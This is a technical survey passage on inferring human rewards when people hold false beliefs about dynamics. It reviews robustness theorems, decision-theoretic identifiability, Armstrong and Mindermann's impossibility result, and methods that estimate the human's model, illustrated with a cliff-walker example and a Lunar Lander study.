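In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model is not robust to any error in the dynamics if next-state redistribution leaves the model unchanged, even when the inferred reward only has to keep the same optimal policies. Such models include optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. Skalse and Abate expected that the inferred reward would still rank policies in a similar way if $T_H$ was close to $T$, but left the question open. In the 2024 paper, they prove that however small the error in the dynamics,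 no bound $\epsilon$ below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed for these models. The agent therefore can't rule out inferring a reward as far from the truth as an unrelated one.

The proof uses a result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2022). The paper shows that if two sets of dynamics differ on an action, redistribution under the first set can give that action any average reward under the second.

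Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid in which the ground may be slippery. On slippery ground, a person who tries to step right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these landings, while another gives −1 for the direct landing and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so a person who thinks the ground is slippery behaves the same under either. On firm ground only the direct landing happens, so stepping right gives a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

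A tiny mismatch can do as much damage as that large one if the rewards are large enough. Suppose the walker knows that the edge is safe. One step of the detour ends on dry ground 51 per cent of the time and in a puddle 49 per cent of the time, but the walker thinks the odds are even. The walker cares enormously about puddles, with a reward of 499 for dry ground and −501 for the puddle. At even odds, the average reward for that step is −1, so the walker values the detour at 3 and takes the edge path 98 per cent of the time, as somebody who doesn't mind puddles would.

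An agent that assumes the walker knows the true odds concludes that the detour is worth 3. In fact, the average reward for that step is $0.51 \times 499 - 0.49 \times 501 = 9$, and the detour is worth 13. The agent therefore takes the edge path, and the walker loses 6. Halving the error in the odds and doubling the amount at stake leaves the loss the same, so even a very small error can cause this loss if the stakes are large enough.

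A wrong discount factor has a similar effect through potential shaping. Suppose the reward is 900 higher for the step that reaches the bench and 1,000 lower for the step that leaves it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two changes cancel exactly, and a person who discounts at that rate ignores the bench. With $\gamma = 0.89$ the same changes give a net gain of 10. Skalse and Abate prove that models unaffected by potential shaping again fail for every $\epsilon$ below 0.5, as long as actions have some influence on what happens next. This is a problem in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount vary widely.

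By contrast, an agent can be wrong about $\beta$ without harm, because the error changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Boltzmann rationality is robust to any error in $\beta$ under both definitions.

### Whether the reward must depend on the next state

The proof about dynamics relies on rewards that vary with the next state, because redistribution can't change a reward of the form $r(s, a)$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues say their strong result depends on this, and Skalse and Abate warn their negative results might not hold for a restricted set of rewards.

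But an agent that works only with $r(s, a)$ can make the same error. If the walker in the puddle example receives the 500 or −500 one step later, as a reward for leaving the dry or the wet square, the reward depends only on the current state and action. The walker still values the detour at 3, the detour is still worth 13, and an agent that assumes a shared model still loses 6. The formula for $\hat{r}$ gives the same answer. The walker misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, and the two next states differ in value by 1,000, so the spurious penalty is 10.

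A limit on the size of the rewards helps more. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size and every state has the same number of actions, the soft values differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\delta$ now be the largest misplaced probability for any action. An agent that finds the best policy for $\hat{r}$ under the true dynamics then loses at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\, \delta\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

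compared with the best policy for $r$. The bound follows from the size of the spurious term, which can mislead the agent at every step, by making one policy look too good and another too bad. It shrinks to zero as the two models approach each other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it is 3.6, when two policies can differ by up to 20.

This is consistent with the theorems, because their distance ignores scale. Two rewards that make the edge path better by 0.01 and worse by 0.01 are as far apart as any two rewards can be, although confusing them makes almost no difference to the walker. Skalse and Abate point out that such pairs also cause problems for every behavioural model in which policies change smoothly with rewards. The two rewards produce almost identical behaviour, so a slight error in the observed policy is enough to make the agent infer the wrong one. Skalse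 and Abate prove that the problem remains when all rewards have the same overall size.

### Conditions that limit the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They consider an agent that describes the reward with parameters $\theta$ and picks the values that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the person's choice probabilities match the assumed ones and grows as the person's choices become less probable under the assumed model.

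Their first result is as discouraging as Skalse and Abate's. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joystick, then for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a human policy arbitrarily close to the assumed model that leads to a squared error in the inferred parameters of more than half the largest possible. If the parameters are unbounded, so is the error. Each recorded action is the person's most likely choice in its situation, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

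The construction changes the human policy only at the exact actions that were recorded. One exact angle carries almost no probability, so the change hardly affects the divergence, but it determines all the data the agent sees. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. Somebody who strongly favours an angle of 31.4 degrees would normally favour 31.5 degrees almost as much.

Their second result excludes people like this. It requires that the true parameters are identifiable, and that the logarithm of each choice probability, for both the person and the assumed model, curves downwards in the parameters at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action more attractive again. Under these conditions, the expected squared error satisfies

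$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\theta} - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{\pi}$ is the assumed model's policy for the true reward, and the average on the right covers the states that the person visits. For a person with false dynamics, they also show that this average divergence is at most

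$$\frac{2k\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|T_H(s' \mid s, a) - T(s' \mid s, a)\big|,$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. Better knowledge of the human's model therefore leads to a better guarantee about the reward. The guarantee improves slowly, however, because it concerns the squared error. Making the human model ten times more accurate reduces the limit on the error itself by a factor of only about three.

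The guarantee can also be very loose. Curvature is smallest where choices are nearly certain. When the only unknown is the walker's dislike of the edge path, the curvature at the inferred dislike of 10.7 is about 0.0012, so $c$ can be at most about 0.0012. The divergence between the walker's choices and the assumed ones is about 4, so the bound on the squared error is at least 6,500, while the actual squared error is $10.7^2$, or about 114.

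Hong and colleagues acknowledge that even simple navigation problems can violate the curvature condition, so they also ran simulations. In three grids with lava, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a closer, less valuable one. The person underestimated the 30 per cent chance of moving in an unintended direction, and the agent had to infer the value of the goal. In a lunar landing game, the simulated person misjudged the engines' power, and the agent had to infer where the landing pad was. In each case, small divergences were accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward.

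The researchers repeated the landing test with a policy that imitated ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended the assumed model towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the assumed model ended up identical to the players' policy, so the error had to become small. The agent was also estimating only one number, which left little room for the players' false beliefs to show up as strange inferred rewards.

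### How the two results fit together

Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function a person might have, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break it. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case standard. Hong and colleagues exclude such pairs by assumption. The walker who cares enormously about puddles violates their requirement that the reward be identifiable, because at even odds the amount at stake has no effect on any choice. Their bound for false dynamics also contains $R_{\max}$, so it grows without limit if the stakes do.

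The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders, or have very different parameters but rank policies identically. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist, but they avoid measuring performance because a new environment can magnify any small error in the reward, so performance can't be bounded without some knowledge of where the agent will act.

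An agent is therefore less likely to go wrong when the person's behaviour reveals the parts of the reward that matter, when the rewards have a known limit, and when the agent will act under the same dynamics it used for the inference. An accurate model of the person's beliefs is not enough by itself. The frightened walker example meets all these conditions, but the agent still loses 4 because a misplaced probability of 10 per cent is too large when the stakes are 107.

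### Acting despite the mismatch

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence, and designing algorithms that tolerate misspecification. They cite an example of such an algorithm from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021), in which Luca Viano and colleagues study the effects of wrong dynamics and propose a method for reducing them.

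A cautious agent could also apply Lazzati and Metelli's rule and choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose it suspects that the walker believes the risk is somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent. At one extreme, the walker fears a fall but doesn't dislike the edge itself, so the edge path is worth 7. At the other, the walker knows the edge is safe but dislikes it by 10.7, so the edge path is worth −3.7. Always taking the edge path could lose 6.7, and always taking the detour could lose 4. Taking the edge path 37 per cent of the time lowers the worst expected loss to 2.5.

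Caution limits the damage, but the agent now expects to lose something whichever explanation is true. Watching the walker choose between the same two routes again won't show which explanation is right, because every combination of fear and dislike that adds up to 10.7 predicts the same choices.

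## Whether behaviour can separate beliefs from rewards

Fear and dislike can explain the same choice because a choice reflects how likely an outcome seems multiplied by how much the person values it. Decision theorists met this problem long before anyone tried to teach machines what people want. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage all hoped to work out people's probabilities, rather than their rewards, from the bets they would accept.

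### Trading a belief against a value

In Savage's theory, published in 1954, a person chooses among acts without knowing which of several states of the world is the real one. A state here settles everything the person is unsure about, such as whether a rock is loose, and an act $f$ leads to an outcome $f(s)$ in each state. Savage proved that if the choices satisfy certain axioms, the person behaves as if maximising the expected utility $\sum_s p(s)\, u(f(s))$, and the theory seems to yield exactly one belief $p$. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the one-line identity that undermines this conclusion:

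$$\sum_s p(s)\, u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s) \left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\, u(f(s))\right].$$

Here $q$ is any other belief that considers the same states possible. The right-hand side is the expected utility of someone who believes $q$ and values the same outcome differently in different states. Every act has the same expected utility on both sides, so the two people would make the same choice in every bet.

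Two observers can infer different beliefs from the same bets if they measure rewards in different currencies. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a pound if the government wins an election and winning a pound if it loses. An observer who counts in pounds concludes that the person thinks the government has an even chance of winning. But suppose a euro will be worth one pound if the government wins and two pounds if it loses. The person would then be indifferent between winning two euros if the government wins and one euro if it loses, so an observer who counts in euros concludes that the person thinks the probability of a win is one third. The observers agree about which bets the person would accept, but make different assumptions about which currency has the same value whether the government wins or loses.

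The argument has four premises:

- the only evidence is what the person chooses;
- the person maximises expected utility;
- the person can't influence which state is the real one;
- the value of an outcome may depend on the state.

Savage gets a unique belief by rejecting the last premise, but no bet can show that he was right. His axioms include conditions meant to stop values from varying between states, but the same choices satisfy them under both descriptions. Ramsey starts from an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. That doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody indifferent between two bets on an event may still care how it turns out.

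Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, gave up the first premise. They also used the preferences the person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and required the person's actual preferences to be consistent with these. For instance, one could ask the walker which route they would take if the chance of a fall were 1 in 100. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the hypothetical probabilities are arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique belief. It develops a system by Karni and Schmeidler that does guarantee one.

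*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that system. The person ranks acts and also lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome. Because the lotteries have stated odds, their ranking shows how much an outcome is worth in one state compared with another, and the ranking of acts then reveals the person's beliefs. But nobody can award a state, such as the rock being loose, as a prize, so the person has to imagine the choice and report it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

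Other economists gave up the third premise. If people can change the odds of an event, an observer can watch them choose between different odds for the same outcomes. Jacques Drèze concluded that a person's probability for an event is precisely defined only when the person chooses it. Baccelli argued in 2019 that influence over events isn't strictly necessary, because under some assumptions choices can identify the beliefs of people who don't maximise expected utility. That argument doesn't help with a soft-optimal person, whose Q-values are expectations.

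A milder form of the problem appears in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics. It gives every proposition $A$ both a probability $P(A)$ and a desirability $D(A)$. The desirability of "$A$ or $B$", when the two can't both be true, is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability. Put the desirability of a certainty at zero. The ranking of all propositions then stays the same under the change

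$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(1 + c\,D(A)\big), \qquad D'(A) = \frac{D(A)}{1 + c\,D(A)},$$

for any number $c$ that keeps $1 + c\,D(A)$ positive. If rain and dry weather each have a probability of one half, and desirabilities of 1 and −1, then $c = 0.5$ raises the probability of rain to three quarters. Only $c$ is free here, whereas Savage's theory leaves the whole belief free. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, $c$ must be zero and the belief is unique.

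### The same trade in a Markov decision process

The identity carries over to sequences of decisions when the reward may depend on the next state. Let $T'$ be any dynamics that consider the same next states possible as the human's model does. Replace the reward with

$$r'(s, a, s') = \frac{T_H(s' \mid s, a)}{T'(s' \mid s, a)}\big[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V_H(s')\big] - \gamma V_H(s').$$

Averaging $r' + \gamma V_H$ under $T'$ gives $Q_H(s, a)$, so a person with the reward $r'$ and the belief $T'$ behaves the same as the real person. The frightened walker expects a 10 per cent chance of a fall, which is worth −97, and a 90 per cent chance of reaching the goal, which is worth 10. Somebody who puts the risk of a fall at 1 per cent makes the same choices if a fall is worth −970 to them and the goal is worth 9.09.

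The agent has more freedom here than an observer in Savage's theory, because the probabilities in a Markov decision process depend on the action, and the agent can adjust them separately for each action. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) treats dependence on the act, as well as on the state, as a source of ambiguity.

If the reward can be any function of the state and action, the belief doesn't even have to consider the same outcomes possible. Rawat and Rust mention a trivial way to fit any behaviour, which is to set the reward to the logarithm of the choice probability. For a general $\beta$, this reward is

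$$\hat{r}(s, a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the reward for each action is the natural log of the probability that the human takes it, every soft value is zero. The future then has no effect on any choice, so the behaviour fits every possible belief about where actions lead. For the walker who takes the edge path 0.12 per cent of the time, this reward is about −6.7 for setting out along the edge and almost 0 for setting out on the detour. Collecting more behaviour in the same environment can't rule this reward out. On the grid of 100 squares with four actions, a fully known policy gives 300 numbers, while the reward and the belief together have 40,000 unknowns.

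### Every reward fits some planner

These arguments still assume that the person plans sensibly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for false beliefs, forgetfulness, temptation and every other bias. The agent knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

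When the planner is unknown, observed behaviour can't rule out any reward function. A planner that returns the observed policy $\pi$ whatever reward it receives is compatible with every reward function. Demonstrations in several environments can narrow down the reward if the planner is known, but they can't otherwise, because an unknown planner may do anything in a new environment.

This ambiguity can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the agent adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if there are two routes and the agent knows nothing about the walker's reward, it does best to toss a coin. On average, it then loses half the difference in reward between the routes, whichever is better.

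Three pairs work for any behaviour. Applied to a walker who takes the detour, they give these descriptions:

| Planner | Reward | The walker |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for the action taken, 0 for any other | enjoys every step of the detour for its own sake |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | wants nothing and takes the detour by reflex |
| Anti-rational | −1 for the action taken, 0 for any other | hates every step and always does what they hate most |

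These descriptions seem absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations of data by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. A program that outputs any compatible pair needs only a few more lines to output the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. Conversely, a program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to output one of the three pairs in the table. Together, these facts give

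$$K(\text{pair in the table}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(\text{any compatible pair}) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra lines. No explanation of the behaviour can be much simpler than the absurd ones. Nor can simplicity distinguish the person's true reward from its exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs.

The constants depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0, but only if they already knew the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, and neither does requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. The complexity requirement excludes the pairs in the table, but it still allows a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half the states and the rational planner in the rest.

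Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. One reason they give is that a reasonable pair has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other reason is that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the impossibility result doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would give no reason to choose the reasonable pair even if it were as simple as the absurd ones.

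Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that an agent with some of these assumptions built in could infer preferences. Assuming that the person plans well isn't enough, because different combinations of beliefs and values can still explain the same behaviour.

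In poker, the same action can fit opposite rewards if the player's beliefs also differ. Suppose Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he does. In practice, an observer could learn which reward she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such a judgement already relies on many normative assumptions.

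### Assumptions that break the ambiguity

The agent could assume that the reward depends only on certain features. Suppose it knows what reaching the goal, taking a step and falling are worth to the walker, and assumes that nothing else matters. The walker then cannot dislike the edge itself, so the detour must reflect a belief about the risk of falling. The choice probability of 0.0012 means that the edge path seems 6.7 worse than the detour to the walker. The believed risk $\epsilon$ therefore satisfies $4 - 107\epsilon = -6.7$, which gives 10 per cent.

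If the walker knows that the edge is safe but dislikes heights, the agent mistakes the dislike for fear and takes them along the edge, at a loss of 6.7. An agent that assumes rational expectations makes the opposite mistake. It treats every fear as a dislike, and the frightened walker loses 4.

Another approach is to watch the same person pursue several goals, assuming their beliefs stay the same. This does not help if each goal can have an arbitrary reward function, because on the grid every new goal would supply 300 numbers and add 400 unknowns. If each goal instead adds a single unknown, such as the value of reaching it, the observations can in principle outnumber the unknowns, including the 39,600 in the belief, but only after at least 133 goals. A belief with a simple form requires far fewer goals.

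Changing the goal's value can separate a fear of falling from a dislike of the edge. A walker who falls loses the goal's reward, so the fear grows with the goal's value, while the dislike may stay the same. For example, with noisy choices ($\beta = 0.1$) and the usual goal worth 10, a walker who fears a fall and a walker whose dislike of the edge subtracts 10.7 from the path's reward both take the edge path 34 per cent of the time. When the goal is worth 110, the walker who fears a fall takes it 16 per cent of the time, while the other still takes it 34 per cent of the time. The test fails if people are more anxious about the same path when more is at stake, because their belief about the risk then differs between the two goals.

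A task with a known reward removes one of the unknowns. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game and gets nothing for losing it. Where the players aim then reveals how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

The researchers also had to assume that the beliefs have a simple form. Even with a known reward, behaviour shows at most how good the person expects the result of each action to be. That is one number per action, whereas a belief about where an action leads on the grid has 99. Creating a known reward by paying people is also difficult, because they keep their other wants. A walker who dislikes heights would still dislike them while earning money for each crossing.

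The agent could also ask the walker how likely a fall is. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that researchers should ask people for the per cent chance they assign to events and combine the answers with observed choices, instead of assuming rational expectations. If the walker puts the risk of a fall at 10 per cent, and the agent knows how bad a fall would be, then fear explains the whole gap of 10.7. If the walker says 5 per cent, fear explains half of the gap, and a dislike of the edge must explain the rest.

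Many economists have been reluctant to use such answers. Baccelli notes that the revealed preference method, still the official doctrine of economics, excludes verbal reports. One reason for caution is that small errors in the answers matter when the stakes are high. Each percentage point in the walker's answer changes the inferred dislike by 1.07. Suppose the walker says 10 per cent but acts on a belief of 5 per cent, and so dislikes the edge by 5.35. The agent takes the walker along the edge, which is worth 1.65 to the walker, even though the detour is worth 3.

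Asking people for their rewards raises the same difficulty, because a researcher who misunderstands the biases behind their answers would also be wrong about the rewards used to check an algorithm. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan give this as one reason for using simulated people in *Human irrationality*.

### A railing on the edge path

Changing what the person believes, while leaving the rest of the situation alone, is a more direct test. Suppose the city puts a railing along the edge and the walker trusts it completely. If the walker took the detour out of fear, the edge path is now worth 7 to them, and with $\beta = 1$ they take it 98 per cent of the time. If the walker disliked the edge, the path is still worth −3.7, and they go on taking it 0.12 per cent of the time. Mixtures of fear and dislike that were indistinguishable before the railing now give different predictions:

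| Believed risk before the railing | Dislike of the edge | Edge path before | Edge path after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.12% | 98.2% |
| 8% | 2.14 | 0.12% | 86.5% |
| 5% | 5.35 | 0.12% | 20.6% |
| 0% | 10.7 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

A single walk is often enough to distinguish pure fear from pure dislike. Taking the edge path is about 800 times as probable under fear as under dislike, and taking the detour is about 56 times as probable under dislike.

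In reality nobody falls, so the railing, like the guide's visit, changes the walker's belief but not the true dynamics. But in the earlier results about two environments, the true dynamics change and the demonstrator knows both versions.

The test depends on how much the walker trusts the railing. A frightened walker who thinks the railing only halves the risk takes the edge path 20.6 per cent of the time, as often as a walker who trusts it fully but whose dislike of the edge is 5.35. A walker who doesn't notice the railing keeps to the detour, and the agent wrongly concludes that they dislike the edge. Asking the walker about the railing helps, as does checking whether they rely on it elsewhere.

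The reward must also stay the same. Somebody who knows they won't fall may still hate looking at an open drop, so a railing that makes the view less unpleasant could change their behaviour just as it changes a frightened person's. The railing is also part of the state, so an agent that allows any reward function can always suppose that the walker dislikes edges without railings. Telling the walker that the edge is safe avoids this difficulty, because nothing on the path changes. But Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner could react to the words as well. No experiment can rule out every alternative explanation without some assumption about what people can plausibly want and how they respond to information.

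Even a successful test does not separate the probability a person assigns to an outcome from the value they place on it. The railing shows that the walker was afraid of falling, but not whether they thought a fall was likely or thought it would be terrible. A 10 per cent risk of a total payoff of −100 and a 1 per cent risk of −1,063 both lower the value of the edge path by 10.7, and the railing removes either risk.

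The difference matters on a path where the true risk is 1 per cent. If both walkers know this risk, the edge path is worth 5.93 to the one who values a fall at −100 and −3.7 to the other. The agent could tell them apart by putting up a sign saying that 1 in 100 people fall. If both believe it, the first walker would take the edge path 95 per cent of the time and the second 0.12 per cent. The sign turns the hypothetical question of Schmeidler and colleagues into a real choice, but only if people accept the stated odds.

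### When a false belief reveals more

*Human irrationality* shows that false beliefs, which so far have only made the agent's task harder, can also make it easier if the agent knows what they are. Suppose the walker always takes the path they believe is worth more, and the agent wants to know whether their dislike of the edge is 0 or 2. A walker with accurate beliefs takes the edge path in both cases, since it is worth 7 or 5 and the detour is worth 3, so the agent learns nothing. If the walker believes there is a 3 per cent risk of a fall, they value the edge path at 3.79 without the dislike and 1.79 with it. They then take the edge path only if they don't have the dislike, and the agent can tell which is true from one walk. If they believed the risk was 10 per cent, they would take the detour in both cases, and the agent would again learn nothing.

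Chan and colleagues measure how much behaviour reveals about the reward using mutual information, which is how much knowing the policy reduces the agent's uncertainty about the reward. They prove that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational rule reveals it completely. Boltzmann-rational behaviour can also reveal it completely, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another.

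They then simulated various biases in 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The program observed 30 actions and had a correct model of the bias. When each bias was set to the strength that helped most, the program learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, except when the bias was in how people perceive gains and losses.

The two most informative biases were false beliefs about the dynamics. The most informative was strong optimism, which multiplies the probability of each next state by the exponential of $\omega$ times its value, with $\omega = 3.16$. In a separate grid test, a rational person next to a hole stepped away from it whatever the rewards were, while an optimist risked the hole to head for the larger reward. The second was a belief that makes outcomes seem more equally likely, by raising each probability to the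 power 0.1 and rescaling, which turns a 90 per cent chance into about 55 per cent.

A driving simulation gave a similar result for short-sighted planning. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four candidate rewards, so the program learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, which removed about half of the program's uncertainty.

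These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the program treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Chan and colleagues suggest that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't reveal the bias, so an agent also needs surveys, known rewards, trusted railings or some other outside source of knowledge about the person. That knowledge doesn't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, a program given the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

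## Methods that estimate the human's model

An agent must make some assumption to estimate $T_H$, and existing methods differ mainly in what they assume. Some assume that the agent knows what the person wants in a few practice tasks. Others assume that the person's beliefs are nearly accurate, that those beliefs have a simple form, or that the person plans the same way everywhere. Researchers published most of these methods between 2016 and 2023 and tested them mainly on simulated people.

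### Practice tasks with known rewards

In Reddy and colleagues' method, the agent first watches the person perform practice tasks whose rewards it knows, and estimates $T_H$ from the person's actions. It then uses this estimate in place of the true dynamics to infer the reward in a new task.

Suppose that practice walks have shown the agent that the walker expects a 10 per cent risk of a fall on any path along the cliff. A new cliff path leads in three steps to a viewpoint of unknown value $g$, and a fall would again leave a total of −100. The walker takes this path half the time and otherwise takes the detour to the usual goal, which is worth 3. The two must therefore seem equally good:

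$$0.9\,(g - 3) - 0.1 \times 100 = 3,$$

which gives $g \approx 17.4$. An agent that assumes the walker knows the path is safe solves $g - 3 = 3$ instead and gets 6. Reaching the usual goal is worth 10, so this agent concludes that the walker likes the viewpoint less than the goal, when the reverse is true.

To estimate $T_H$ from the practice tasks, the agent needs a link between the rewards it knows, the actions it sees and the beliefs it doesn't see. The soft Bellman equations supply one. For practice task $i$ with reward $r_i$, let $Q_i$ be a trial Q-function and $V_i$ its soft value. The Bellman error is

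$$\delta_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) - \sum_{s'} T_H(s' \mid s, a)\left[r_i(s, a, s') + \gamma\, V_i(s')\right].$$

It is zero everywhere if $Q_i$ is what somebody with the reward $r_i$ and the belief $T_H$ would calculate. A nested algorithm like Rust's would solve the equations afresh for every trial $T_H$. Reddy and colleagues' method, inverse soft Q-learning, instead adjusts $T_H$ and all the Q-functions together to minimise

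$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s, a)^2,$$

where the sum on the left covers the recorded actions. That sum is small when the Q-functions make those actions probable. The sum on the right penalises Q-functions that don't follow from $T_H$ and the known reward, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the penalty. Each task has its own Q-function, but all of them share one $T_H$, so every task adds evidence about the same beliefs. If positions and speeds vary continuously, the program checks the Bellman error only at a random sample of states. It also assumes that the person expects a single definite outcome from each action.

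One practice task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. A walker who sets out on the detour may fear the edge, or may think that the detour's first step leads straight to the goal. A belief that every action leads to the best possible state can explain almost any behaviour in a single task, but it fails to explain what the same person does when pursuing a different goal. For example, someone who thought the detour's first step led straight to the original goal would not take that step to reach the bench.

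Reddy and colleagues also offer a way to restrict $T_H$, which they call the action-intent prior. It assumes that people are wrong only about which action has which effect:

$$T_H(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} T(s' \mid s, a')\, f(a' \mid s, a).$$

Here $f(a' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that a person who chooses $a$ expects the effect that $a'$ really has. On a grid of 49 squares with four actions, an unrestricted belief has 9,408 free parameters, while $f$ has 588. But $f$ cannot represent the walker's fear that an action on the edge path will lead to a fall, because no action there really does.

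Their first tests used a grid of this size and simulated users who were wrong about what their buttons did. One user's "left" button might move them down everywhere, while another user's confusion varied from square to square. The program received 1,000 demonstrations per practice task. Its estimate of $T_H$ became more accurate with more practice tasks, and confusion that was the same everywhere was much easier to learn. The action-intent prior helped in that case but had mixed effects when the confusion varied between squares.

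The researchers then inferred unknown rewards from users with the uniform confusion. A standard maximum causal entropy program failed to find the rewards when it used the true dynamics, but found them accurately when it used the estimated $T_H$. Another simulated user steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist. The researchers recovered that belief too, estimating that the user expected none of the point's speed to carry over from one moment to the next.

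The researchers tested the method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Participants had five attempts at each of nine practice tasks, each with a different landing site. The program assumed that players wanted to land between the flags without crashing, flying out of bounds, moving fast or tilting. It then searched for the version of the game's physics in which the players' actions made the most sense.

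Seven settings, including game speed and engine power, controlled the physics. The program compared 100 random combinations of them, and game speed mattered far more than the rest. The players' actions fitted a slower game than the one they were playing. The researchers then refitted the model to each participant separately and got the same model they had obtained from earlier participants.

Whenever the player pressed a key, the program used this model to calculate where the slower game would have taken the spacecraft, then fired whichever real engines would come closest to that result. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were significant. They performed 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which let them steady the craft with quick corrections. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried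 out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. Nobody knows a player's true $T_H$, so Reddy and colleagues infer the accuracy of their estimate from the success of the assistance. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped even players who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. The program inferred only where a player wanted to go next, so the evidence that the method recovers unknown rewards comes from the simulation.

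Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and that larger models would need better restrictions on $T_H$. A small model may still be adequate if it predicts choices well. In the simulations by Hong and colleagues, errors in the inferred reward were more closely related to the gap between the assumed and actual choices than to the gap between the assumed and true dynamics. An agent can test its predictions by holding back a practice task, where the reward is known, and checking whether the estimated $T_H$ predicts what the person does.

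### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Often there are no practice tasks, and the agent has to estimate the human's preferences and the human's model from the same behaviour. Joint estimation then needs some other restriction, because a person who avoids something out of fear can make the same choices as one who dislikes it.

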